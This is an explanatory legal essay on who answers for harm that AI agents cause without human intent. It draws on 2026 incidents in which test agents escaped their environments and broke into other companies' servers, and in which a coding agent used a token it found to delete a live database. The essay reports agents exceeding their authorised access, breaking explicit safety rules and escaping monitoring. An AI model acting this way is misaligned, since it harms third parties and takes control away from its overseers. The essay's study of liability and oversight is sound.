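# Responsibility for harm that automated systems cause without anyone's intent

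## What "the machine did it" claims, and the legal terms needed to judge it

When an automated system hurts someone or damages property without anyone intending it, a court may have to decide who, if anyone, is legally responsible. This question arose with factory machinery long before computers, and lawyers have settled terms for discussing it. It returned to the news in 2026, when four companies disclosed that AI models had broken into other organisations' computers during testing.

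The first disclosure came on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, reported that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers (OpenAI, 2026). The models were working as AI agents, meaning that they used software tools to carry out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. The task was ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws, and OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure the full extent of their abilities. OpenAI had therefore told the models to hack, but only the targets set up for the test. *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, stresses that nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. The agents got out of a test environment that was supposed to keep them off the open internet, inferred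 that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

In a technical report of 26 August, OpenAI dated the escape to 8 July and the intrusion to 11–13 July. The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the servers behind Hugging Face's live service. They took passwords, access keys and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it publicly on 16 July, before anyone knew whose model was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company reported the intrusion to law enforcement and found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI noticed odd activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to the intrusion a day later.

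Both companies described the attack as lacking malice. OpenAI called the models "hyperfocused" on the test and their actions "unintended". Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Three more companies then disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that a search of 141,006 of the company's test runs found six in which its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's instructions had wrongly said that the models were in a simulation with no internet access. Meta disclosed on 5 August, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had hacked one company. Google confirmed on 18 September that its Gemini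 model had got into three companies' systems in May (Sabin, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, 2026). Irregular, an outside testing firm, was involved in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases. Pardesi, Sultan and Dey, reporting for Reuters on the Meta case, noted that Meta's and Anthropic's models used an internet connection left open by mistake, whereas OpenAI's models in the July case had forced their way out.

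### Four claims in one

Someone who says of such an event that "the machine did it" may be making any of four claims, and usually slides from the first to the last:

1. The machine acted.
2. No person intended the harm.
3. No person could have prevented it.
4. So no person answers for it.

Each of these can be true while the next is false.

The records that the agents left make it appealing to say that the machine acted. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reproduces written reasoning in which one agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and carried on, while others called what they found on the agents' shared message board unethical and declined to join in. Whether such text shows action in the full sense is disputed. Even if it does, a person may still have intended the harm. A thief who releases an AI agent into a bank's network intends the theft, no matter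 how many of the steps the agent chooses on its own. Kash Patel, the director of the FBI, seems to have had such people in mind when he told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue those who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act" (quoted in Tucker, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, 2026).

A lack of intent also doesn't show that nobody could have stopped the harm. The best evidence is OpenAI's own chronology. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI took the affected service offline. It made repairs and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July,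 and the agents were back on the internet on 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) leads with these missed signals.

OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring the models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI improved that system after the breach, when it knew what to look for, so the admission is weaker than it seems. But in July it already had similar monitors on many of its training runs and had not put them on these tests.

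In the technical report it published on 26 August, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in its blog post of the same day it wrote that they "should have". "Should have" is close to an admission of fault, while "could have" concedes only that prevention was possible. OpenAI qualified both statements with the phrase "with the benefit of hindsight", but a court judges fault by what a reasonable person would have done with the information available at the time, not by hindsight.

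Someone may be held responsible for harm even if nobody could have prevented it. Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the AI companies to the owner of a tiger who put no lock on the cage. In his comparison, the owner is responsible because the lock was missing. Under the stricter traditional rule in England and America, a tiger's keeper generally has to pay for a mauling even if the lock was sound and a storm broke the cage open.

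### Who answers, and to whom

The developer builds or trains the system, the deployer puts it into use and sets its access and limits, and the user gives it a task within those limits. If a hospital buys scheduling software, the software firm is the developer, the hospital is the deployer and the clerk who runs it is the user. One party can hold several roles. In the July test, OpenAI was both developer and deployer.

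The tests that involved Irregular are harder to classify because the deployer's job was in effect split between Anthropic and Irregular, and each could reasonably blame the other. Anthropic wrote the instructions, which ruled out any internet access, but Irregular supplied an environment that had it. Anthropic attributed the mismatch to a misunderstanding between the two firms. A source told Sabin that the AI companies and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards.

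Anyone in these roles may face two kinds of legal proceeding. In a civil case, the injured party sues, normally for money, and must show that its version of events is more likely than not. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and may obtain a fine or a prison sentence. One event can lead to both. Hugging Face might sue OpenAI for the cost of rebuilding its systems whether or not a prosecutor pursued the case. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, while the FBI had announced no investigation by 24 September.

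A crime normally consists of an act and a mental element, or *mens rea*. The act covers the forbidden conduct and any circumstances or results that the offence includes. The mental element is the state of mind that the offence requires. A man who walks off with a stranger's umbrella, thinking it his own, has done the act of theft without the mental element, so he is not guilty of theft. Hacking statutes likewise forbid access to a computer without permission but also require intent or knowledge. Mishcon de Reya doubts for this reason that the British offence would fit the OpenAI case.

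A company has no mind or hands of its own, so lawyers rely on attribution, the rule by which one party's conduct or state of mind counts as another's. If a director's knowledge counts as the company's, the company can commit an offence that requires knowledge. Vicarious liability instead makes an employer pay for a wrong that remains the employee's, as when a delivery driver runs someone over on the job.

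### The levels of fault, from purpose to none

Offences and civil claims vary in how much fault they require. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code of 1962, a template that many US states have drawn on, ranks four states of mind: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Liability that requires no fault sits below all four.

A mail-order company uses wheeled robots to carry shelves around its warehouse. A robotics firm built the robots, and the company sets their routes and speeds. One robot turns into an aisle where a visitor is standing and breaks her leg. Nobody was steering it. The company first responds that the robot did it.

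To prove purpose, a prosecutor would have to show that somebody wanted the visitor hurt. For example, an employee with a grudge might have known where she would be standing and sent the robot there to hit her. The evidence would be a threatening message, or a change of route with no business reason. The employee would not be excused because the robot planned its own path around the shelves. If nobody wanted her hurt, the charge fails, and the company's response is a good answer to it.

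A person acts with knowledge when they are aware that harm is practically certain, even if they don't want it to happen. Suppose the warehouse manager has switched off the sensors that detect people because they kept halting the robots. The manager then sends a tour party down the busiest lane at the busiest hour, regretting that someone will be hit but unwilling to lose the time. The prosecutor has to prove that the manager knew the sensors were off and saw a collision as practically certain. For many offences, English law does not treat knowledge as a separate level of fault, but a jury may find intention where the defendant foresaw the result as virtually certain.

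Most real cases involve lower levels of fault, such as recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. Suppose now that the sensors are on, but the manager has read three reports of near misses and knows that the robots sometimes fail to detect a person who is standing still. The manager keeps them at full speed to clear a holiday backlog and hopes no one gets hurt. An injury was never certain, or even likely on a given day. The prosecutor must prove that the manager was aware of the risk and did not have a good enough reason for taking it. Minutes of a meeting at which the manager discussed the reports would be strong evidence of awareness. A hospital that ran the same robots at the same speed to get blood to an operating theatre might have a defence that a mail-order company lacks, because it had a better reason to take the risk.

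A manager who leaves the reports unread may therefore escape the charge of recklessness that one who read them could face. Negligence covers the manager who didn't read them. It means failing to take the care that a reasonable person would take, whether or not one noticed the risk, so the visitor who sues doesn't have to prove what anyone was thinking. She has to show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused her injury, and that the injury was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person in the company's position would have seen that kind of injury as possible. Her evidence would be what other warehouses do, what the unread reports contained, and how little a barrier or a lower speed would have cost. She loses if the company took every sensible precaution and the sensor failed in a way that nobody had met before. Where negligence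 is a crime, the prosecution usually has to prove a gross departure from reasonable care, not just an ordinary lapse.

Under strict liability, the visitor would have to prove only that the company operated the robot and that the robot broke her leg. The company would be liable even if it had maintained the robot well. But strict liability applies only where a statute or a line of court decisions has imposed it, so she would first have to find a rule that covers warehouse robots. If she sued the robotics firm over a defective product, she would have to prove the defect, but not that the firm had been careless in making the robot.

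The company's response does not answer an accusation of recklessness or anything below it. Such an accusation is about the manager's earlier conduct in running the robots at that speed with those sensors, not about steering a robot into a visitor. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor of computer crime, told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes for a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". Nelson's tiger example also involves recklessness, since the owner "knew it could have" done something bad. An owner who had never thought about the risk would be negligent instead.

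A party is liable if the law can make it pay or punish it, and culpable if it deserves blame. The careful company under strict liability is liable but not culpable. A manager who ran the robots recklessly while the aisles were empty is culpable but owes visitors nothing. Philosophers also worry about responsibility gaps, which are harms where blame seems due but no person meets the conditions for it.

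Company statements after an accident often blur the two ideas. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", and tied this to a "blameless postmortem culture", the engineers' practice of studying a failure without looking for a culprit. Anthropic thereby committed to fixing things but admitted neither liability nor blame, and a court would have to establish both from the facts.

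## Whether a tool-like system can act

Many lawyers and officials deny that the machine acted at all. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Only something with intentions can act.
2. Present AI systems have no intentions.
3. So the AI system did nothing.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but it leaves open who did act. When a tree falls on a car, the tree has done nothing in this sense, and often nobody else has either. A company could use the same argument to present a break-in as an accident, like a storm. To rule this out, supporters of the tool view add that an AI system is an instrument, so the people who use it do whatever it does. Supporters of the agent view reply that some AI systems perform actions of their own, whether or not they are persons or deserve blame.

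American commercial law has contained a version of the tool view since 1999. The official comments on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that nearly every state has adopted, call an automated program the tool of the person who uses it, because it has "no independent volition of its own". The drafters were thinking of programs that place and accept orders.

### Whether acting requires an intention

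The premise that only something with intentions can act comes from the standard account of action, which philosophers trace to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe identified intentional actions as those for which it makes sense to ask the person "Why?" and expect a reason. In her example, a man pumps drinking water to a house from a source that someone has poisoned. If he says he is pumping to fill the tank, he is filling it intentionally. If he doesn't know about the poison, he is still poisoning the household, but not intentionally. Anscombe held that pumping, filling the tank and poisoning the household are one action under several descriptions.

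In his 1963 essay *Actions, Reasons, and Causes*, Davidson argued that people act for a reason when a desire and a belief together cause what they do. For example, someone flips a switch because they want light and believe the switch will provide it. If a prowler outside sees the light and learns that somebody is home, the person has alerted the prowler without meaning to. Davidson later concluded that an event is a person's action if it is intentional under at least one description, such as "flipping the switch".

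On the standard account, anyone who acts must intend something, but they need not intend the harm. A deployer may therefore have broken in somewhere even if it never meant to. OpenAI's staff started the July test on purpose. If the break-in was a result of starting the test, one can say on Davidson's account that they broke into Hugging Face unintentionally, just as the person at the switch unintentionally alerted the prowler. Whether anyone committed a crime also depends on the mental element.

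Other philosophers require less of an agent. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders replaced the requirement of a mind with three criteria. An agent must be interactive, meaning that it and its surroundings can affect each other; autonomous, meaning that it can change its own state without an outside trigger; and adaptable, meaning that experience can change the rules by which it behaves. They thought such an agent could be a source of good or evil, and that people might correct or delete it for that reason, but they did not think it would be responsible in the way a person is.

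Whether a system counts as an agent depends on how closely the observer looks. A program that learns to play noughts and crosses seems to change its rules to someone who watches only its moves, but someone who reads the code sees a fixed set of instructions. Floridi and Sanders accepted this and wanted observers to state the level at which they were describing the system. A court would still have to pick a level, and the two sides would argue for different ones.

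In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett argued that something has beliefs and desires if people can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. For example, the practical way to predict a chess computer's next move is to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules. Dennett extended this even to thermostats, though he regarded them as the most minimal case.

Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), compared AI systems to companies. Both can have states that represent the world and states that move them towards some outcomes rather than others, and both can act accordingly. A company can act on a policy that its board adopted through a series of majority votes, even if no director supports the whole policy. List argued that AI systems could be agents in the same sense, and treated whether they are fit to bear responsibility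 as a further question.

Deborah Johnson took the opposite side in *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006). She granted that a computer's internal states cause its behaviour and that this behaviour can harm people, but she held that moral agency also requires an intention to act, which arises from an agent's freedom and which computers lack. She still did not consider computers morally neutral, as rocks are, because designers build purposes into them and users put those purposes to work, so the system's behaviour remains part of what those people do. A landmine, for example, kills because its designer and the soldier who laid it meant it to, even if the soldier is a hundred miles away when it explodes.

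Deborah Johnson explains why people are still involved when nobody is operating the system, an explanation missing from the bare argument. Her explanation is less convincing when a system does something that neither its designer nor its user intended.

### Whether AI agents have intentions

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) disputes the claim that AI systems have no intentions. Drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman, it suggests that an intention is largely a plan or disposition to take steps that further a goal and avoid steps that would frustrate it. A system could have such an intention without any feelings or experiences.

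Some recent incidents fit that description well. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes one from late April at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The company was using a coding agent made by Cursor and powered by Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. The agent ran into a problem with its credentials while it was working in a staging environment, a copy of a service used for trying out changes. It found an access token for PocketOS's cloud provider in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the live database, which also deleted the backups. The episode took about nine seconds, and nobody had to confirm anything.

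No instruction called for that deletion. The simplest explanation is that the agent was trying to clear the credential problem and took the token to do so. The July intrusion has the same pattern over several days, with the break-in as a means of getting the test answers. Unlike these systems, a hammer does not look for another way to proceed when it meets an obstacle.

The agents' own words are weaker evidence than their behaviour. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a language model's written explanation can leave out what drove its answer. When they arranged worked examples so that the right answer was always option A, the models tended to choose A even when it was wrong, and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. Models have changed a great deal since then, but O'Keefe and colleagues similarly warn that the absence of a guilty thought from the written reasoning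 is poor evidence of innocence. The PocketOS agent also produced what Brinsa calls a confession, listing the principles it had violated, but it wrote the list after the deletion, so the list is weak evidence of what led to it.

In the July records, some of OpenAI's agents carried on with the attack while others declined to join in. Any intention therefore seems to have belonged to particular runs rather than to the model itself, and a court examining "the model's intention" would have to decide which run counted.

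The system may have acted even though its goal came from OpenAI, which set the test. A hired burglar also gets his goal from someone else, but he still chooses which window to enter through.

The argument that AI agents cannot act, because acting requires an intention and they have none, works only if "intention" has the same meaning in both premises. If it means a plan that guides behaviour, acting plausibly requires one, but current AI agents seem to have such plans. If it means a conscious aim, nobody has shown that AI agents have one, but acting probably does not require one either, since the law has treated companies as acting for centuries and they are not conscious.

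### A thermostat, a guard dog, a welding robot and a coding agent

The accounts are easier to compare when applied to four familiar systems. The robot repeats a stored movement on a production line, and the coding agent is like the one at PocketOS.

| Can it act? | Anscombe and Davidson | Floridi and Sanders | Dennett | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No, because it responds only to the temperature | Barely | Barely |
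| Guard dog | Yes for Anscombe, no for Davidson | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Welding robot | No | No, because its rules stay fixed | Barely, since its program predicts its movements | No, unless it senses and corrects its own errors |
| Coding agent | Disputed | Yes, as its users see it | Yes | Yes |

Philosophers of the standard account disagree about whether the dog can act. Anscombe thought that animals have intentions even though they cannot state them, and gave the example of a cat stalking a bird. Davidson thought that having beliefs requires language, which the dog lacks. Oddly, Davidson's requirement puts the coding agent closer to acting than the dog, because the agent can at least produce an answer to the question "Why?". It is disputed whether that answer reports a reason. On Deborah Johnson's account, none of the three artefacts is a moral agent, though all three have purposes that people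 gave them.

The dog is the most useful of the four for legal purposes. Most people would agree that a dog that bites a postman has done something, but nobody infers that its owner is therefore free of responsibility. Lawyers still ask whether the owner shut the gate, or whether a statute makes the owner pay regardless. A coding agent could likewise act in every sense in the table without giving its deployer a defence.

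### The tool view at the Federal Trade Commission

At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, bluntly expressed the view that AI agents are tools. He was asked about OpenAI's report to Australia that one of its agents had hacked a government health website. According to *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI* (Bolt, 2026), Ferguson said he would keep resisting the "anthropomorphizing of these tools" and rejected the idea that they break loose or have wills and desires of their own. He said that in many cases where a company had announced a loss of control, the audit trails, which log what a system received and did, showed that the agents "were instructed to go do things and they did it". He compared an agent to a hammer and said that the man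 who wielded it should suffer the consequences.

Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson also described human-sounding language about AI agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability.

Ferguson's claim about audit trails covers only "a lot of these circumstances", and he named no case in that answer. It fits some known incidents better than others. In Anthropic's incidents, much of the error was in the instructions people had written. OpenAI's order to hack did not extend to Hugging Face. The PocketOS log would count against his claim, because the company had given the agent explicit safety rules and the agent broke them. Anthropic has also disclosed that its models sent a fake tip to police during testing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The CyberScoop reporter Derek Johnson writes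 in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026) that nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or another leading AI company directed, asked or even suggested that agents hack victims.

Ferguson and CyberScoop can both be right about the July case because they describe the instruction differently. If a landlord sends a locksmith to open the doors at number 12 and he also opens those at number 14, the landlord did tell him to open doors, but nobody told him to open the ones at number 14. Similarly, an audit trail can prove that OpenAI ordered hacking and supplied the means without proving that it ordered this break-in.

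The tool view also requires identifying who was using the tool. In September 2024 Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that the agency should not penalise the maker of a general-purpose tool for deception its customers might commit. The FTC set the Rytr order aside in December 2025. One reason, according to Holland & Knight (2026), was that the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew or had reason to know of unlawful use.

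Ferguson's two positions are consistent, because Rytr made a tool that its customers used, whereas in July OpenAI was both maker and user. According to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*, he has suggested that developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests should be liable for harm from any resulting hacks. But his reasoning in the Rytr case would tend to protect Anthropic from liability in the PocketOS case, where other companies had built and used the coding product.

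A senior FTC official said on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. It would also seek information from METR, a research group that Anthropic and OpenAI had used to investigate their incidents. The Milwaukee Sun calls this the first official American enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents. By 15 October the FTC had subpoenaed both companies, as it confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Each subpoena is 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands.

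The FTC can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices, and has used that power against some that failed to take reasonable measures to protect consumers' data. Such a case would concern what the company did before the incident, so the FTC could win it even if it rejected the tool view and accepted that the agent had acted.

### Legal duties for systems that are not persons

O'Keefe and colleagues defend a version of the agent view that does not make AI agents persons. A legal person has both rights and duties, but the law can separate them. It protects young children and people in comas while imposing few or no duties on them. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents have duties without necessarily having rights. They call an entity a "legal actor" if the law recognises its actions as its own and imposes duties on it. They acknowledge that the main historical precedent for duties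 without rights is slavery, which they reject as a model.

One reply to the view that an AI system is only a tool compares it to a knife. When someone is stabbed, people rightly blame the stabber and not the knife. But if a knife could perceive that someone was about to commit murder with it, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. An AI agent can read a law, reason about whether a step would break it, and choose a different step. A thermostat, a welding robot and a dog cannot do this. The dog can act, but its actions cannot break the law as it now stands.

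Many legal duties involve a state of mind, and O'Keefe and colleagues offer several ways to establish one for an AI agent. A court might treat the agent as knowing any information someone had given it for the task. It might infer intent from the agent's instructions, its training, its written reasoning or, eventually, scientific study of its internal workings. Lawmakers could also write offences for AI agents that don't require a mental element. An agent would then break the rule against deceptive statements in business if it made one when a reasonable person with the same information would have expected harm.

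The proposal imposes duties on agents that own nothing and cannot go to prison, so it relies on people to enforce them. Developers and deployers would have to make sure that their agents follow the law, and in sensitive settings such as government they might have to demonstrate this before putting an agent to work. O'Keefe and colleagues deny that this lets companies off, arguing that creating and directing a new kind of actor is a more serious responsibility than selling a tool. They are proposing new law, though, mainly for future systems as competent as human experts.

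Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, argues that an autonomous AI agent is responsible for its own choices, but that its owner has the "ultimate responsibility" for it. The argument relies on Promise Theory, which models cooperation between independent parties and starts from the rule that no party can make a promise on another's behalf. It follows that whoever receives a request is responsible for accepting it. However, Burgess also extends the idea of choice, by proxy, to a lock that accepts only its own key. A notion of choice broad enough to cover locks cannot show that a coding agent is more than a tool.

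### Committing a crime through an innocent agent

Criminal law has long treated a person who commits a crime through someone blameless, called an innocent agent, as having committed it personally. In an English case of 1840, *R v Michael*, a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the child's nurse a bottle of laudanum, an opium mixture, and said that it was medicine. The nurse decided that the baby didn't need it and left it on the mantelpiece, where her five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, even though the poison had reached the baby by a route she never planned.

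The Model Penal Code contains the same rule. A person is accountable for what "an innocent or irresponsible person" does if the first person caused the conduct with the state of mind that the offence requires. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy suggested in 2010 that courts could treat AI systems as innocent agents. Objecting that an AI system is not a person would not help a defendant, because a prosecutor could then treat the system as an instrument, like a gun.

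Suppose someone wants to kill a frail tenant. They could rig his thermostat to cut the heating in January, set a guard dog on him, reprogram a welding robot to swing as he walks past, or have a coding agent disable his medical alarm. If the tenant dies as planned, the killer has committed murder in every case, and the court does not have to decide which of the four can act.

The rule of innocent agency attributes the act to the person behind it, but not an intention they never had. Without that limit, a father would be a thief if his small daughter picked up a stranger's purse. In the July case, no evidence so far suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's servers. Unless such evidence emerges, the rule cannot make the company or its staff guilty of an offence that requires that intention.

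### What each view means for the deployer

On the tool view, the break-in was OpenAI's own act. A prosecutor or claimant would not need to attribute anything the machine did to the company, and could focus on what the company's people knew and how careful they were. This makes the act easier to prove, but it doesn't help prove intent.

On the agent view, the break-in was the AI agent's act, so treating it as OpenAI's requires a rule of attribution. The doctrine of innocent agency applies only where someone intended the crime. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that reports on the OpenAI case would read like a criminal indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But that replacement adds a person whose state of mind a court can judge, and the law has settled rules on when an employer answers for an employee. Stanciuc quotes a warning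 from Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, that "no one could be liable under current law" for some acts of AI agents that would be criminal if a person committed them.

Weil's warning concerns liability for the agent's act. Whether the agent counts as a tool or as an actor, the deployer can also be liable for its own carelessness in choosing the task, granting the access and leaving the system to run. Suppose a car rental firm lost its bookings when the PocketOS database disappeared, and sued. PocketOS deleted the data itself if the agent was a tool; if the agent acted for itself, PocketOS still let it work where it could reach a token that could delete the data. Either way, the firm's lawyers would start by finding out why the token was within the agent's reach.

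## Whether a crime that requires intent can reach the deployer

If a person had done to Hugging Face what OpenAI's agents did, prosecutors would have an ordinary hacking case. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) told clients in July that a human who knowingly exploited a previously unknown flaw to get into another organisation's systems would violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American hacking statute. *AI models are escaping their cages*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, says the conduct would be a felony if a human had done it. Yet nobody had filed criminal charges by 13 October, according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills 2026). The main obstacle is the mental element, because hacking law rests on the assumption that a human intended the break-in (Sokhansanj 2026, *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*).

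### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The CFAA's broadest offence covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information from a protected computer. Almost any machine on the internet qualifies, because the term covers every computer used in interstate commerce or communication.

A prosecutor could easily show that the agents got into Hugging Face's servers and obtained information, including passwords and private code. If the agents were OpenAI's tools, then OpenAI accessed the servers. If they were independent actors, the prosecutor could use a federal law that punishes anyone who "willfully causes" an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves. But the word "willfully" means the prosecutor would still have to prove OpenAI's state of mind.

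The access was also without authorisation. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes how the agents used leaked Hugging Face credentials to request private datasets, then uploaded a malicious dataset that made the servers disclose more credentials. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one small compartment to administrator control across several groups of servers. Hugging Face's invitation to the public to upload datasets, which OpenAI might point to, does not extend to taking over the server that stores them. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court compared authorisation to a gate that is either up or down. The gate to the private repositories was down, and having leaked credentials did not authorise the agents to enter.

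The word "intentionally" makes the case hard to prove. In 1986 Congress used it to replace "knowingly", the word in an earlier law of 1984. The Senate report on the change said that prosecutors should pursue people who clearly intended to enter someone else's files, and not those who got in by mistake or carelessness. A prosecutor would therefore need evidence that somebody at OpenAI meant the agents to enter a computer without permission.

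OpenAI's staff intended the agents to break into the test's target computers. Criminal law sometimes lets a prosecutor transfer an intention from one victim to another, so a man who shoots at his rival and kills a bystander is guilty of murder. But the original intention must be criminal, and OpenAI was entitled to attack the targets it had set up for the test. It is closer to a marksman who fires at a target on a range and hits a walker behind it. The marksman may have been reckless, but he did not intend to shoot anyone.

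Automation alone is no defence. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a self-copying program, that spread across the early internet. He had tried to limit its copying but misjudged the rate, and it crashed computers at universities and military sites. Morris argued that he had not intended the damage. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, holding that under the statute as it then stood, the government had to prove that he intended the unauthorised access, but did not have to prove that he intended the damage. He had written the worm to guess passwords and exploit flaws in other people's machines. Nobody has produced evidence of a similar plan at OpenAI.

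Congress has since split the damage provision into three offences, which vary in the mental element that they attach to the damage.

| CFAA offence | What the defendant must do | Mental element for the result | Obstacle in the July case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or exceed authorised access | None | No evidence that staff meant the agents to get in |
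| Intentional damage | Knowingly send a program, code or command | Intent to cause damage | No evidence that staff wanted any damage |
| Reckless damage | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | Recklessness | No evidence that staff meant the agents to get in |
| Damage and loss | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | None | No evidence that staff meant the agents to get in |

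Damage here means harm to the integrity or availability of data, programs or systems. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, so a prosecutor would probably rely on the commands the agents ran on its servers. Copying a file without altering it is a weaker basis.

The CFAA does not punish a reckless break-in, and it punishes reckless damage only by someone who broke in on purpose. A company that knowingly takes an unjustified risk that its agents will hack strangers therefore commits none of the four offences in the table unless somebody intended the entry or the damage.

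Hugging Face would face the same difficulty if it sued under the CFAA. The statute lets victims recover losses, typically if the losses reach $5,000 within a year, but only from someone who has violated it. Congress also barred CFAA suits over the negligent design or manufacture of software, so a claim that OpenAI was careless would have to rest on other law.

### What prosecutors must be prepared to prove

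The Justice Department's written policy on CFAA charges, which Johnson quotes, requires prosecutors to have evidence that the defendant knew, when acting, the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI connected the odd activity on its systems to the intrusion on 20 July, a week after the intrusion ended. Its staff had learned earlier that agents were reaching the internet, but an agent can do that without breaking into anything. Anthropic's staff believed that their models had no internet connection. Even if that belief was careless, it is evidence against the knowledge that the policy requires.

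This requirement is Justice Department guidance to prosecutors, although Johnson presents it as part of the law. The department can change or drop it, and defendants generally cannot enforce it in court. But only Congress can remove the word "intentionally" from the statute.

Under the policy, prosecutors should also decline cases of good-faith security research, which is work done solely to test, investigate or correct security flaws, in a way designed to avoid harm. OpenAI would struggle to claim that protection for the intrusion itself, because it was measuring what its models could do, and the agents entered Hugging Face to get test answers, not to help repair its defences.

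### The British offence

Under section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, by contrast, a person commits the offence if they cause a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, the intended access is unauthorised, and they know this at the time. They don't have to gain access, so typing a stolen password is enough even if the site rejects it.

Part of this definition would help a prosecutor. OpenAI's staff caused computers to perform functions when they started the test, and they intended the agents to get at data. The intention need not concern any particular computer, so someone who sends a password-guessing program around the internet has no defence in not knowing who the victims would be. But the definition also requires that the staff intended *unauthorised* access and knew it was unauthorised when they started the run. They intended only access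 that they had permission for.

Section 3 of the Act extends to people who are reckless about impairing a computer, but it would not reach the deployer either, because the accused must know that the act itself is unauthorised.

### California's computer-access law and the suit against OpenAI

California's computer crime statute is worded more favourably to a claimant. Section 502 of the state's Penal Code covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission accesses or causes to be accessed" a computer. A claimant therefore has to show that OpenAI knowingly caused the break-in, but not that OpenAI carried it out or that it was OpenAI's purpose.

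Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a legal nonprofit, sued OpenAI under this theory in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. It told the court that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST also alleges that OpenAI took data without permission and introduced a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for malicious code.

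LASST still has to prove knowledge. The Penal Code defines "knowingly" as knowing the relevant facts, not knowing that the conduct is illegal. Ignorance of the law is therefore no defence, but OpenAI can still argue that it did not know about the break-in. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards. According to the complaint, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory, an internal software store, to reach the internet by 26 May. They seized administrator control of it on 26 June, and OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July after taking Artifactory offline for two days. This shows that OpenAI knew the agents could get out, but it is less clear that OpenAI knew they were entering, or would enter, other people's computers.

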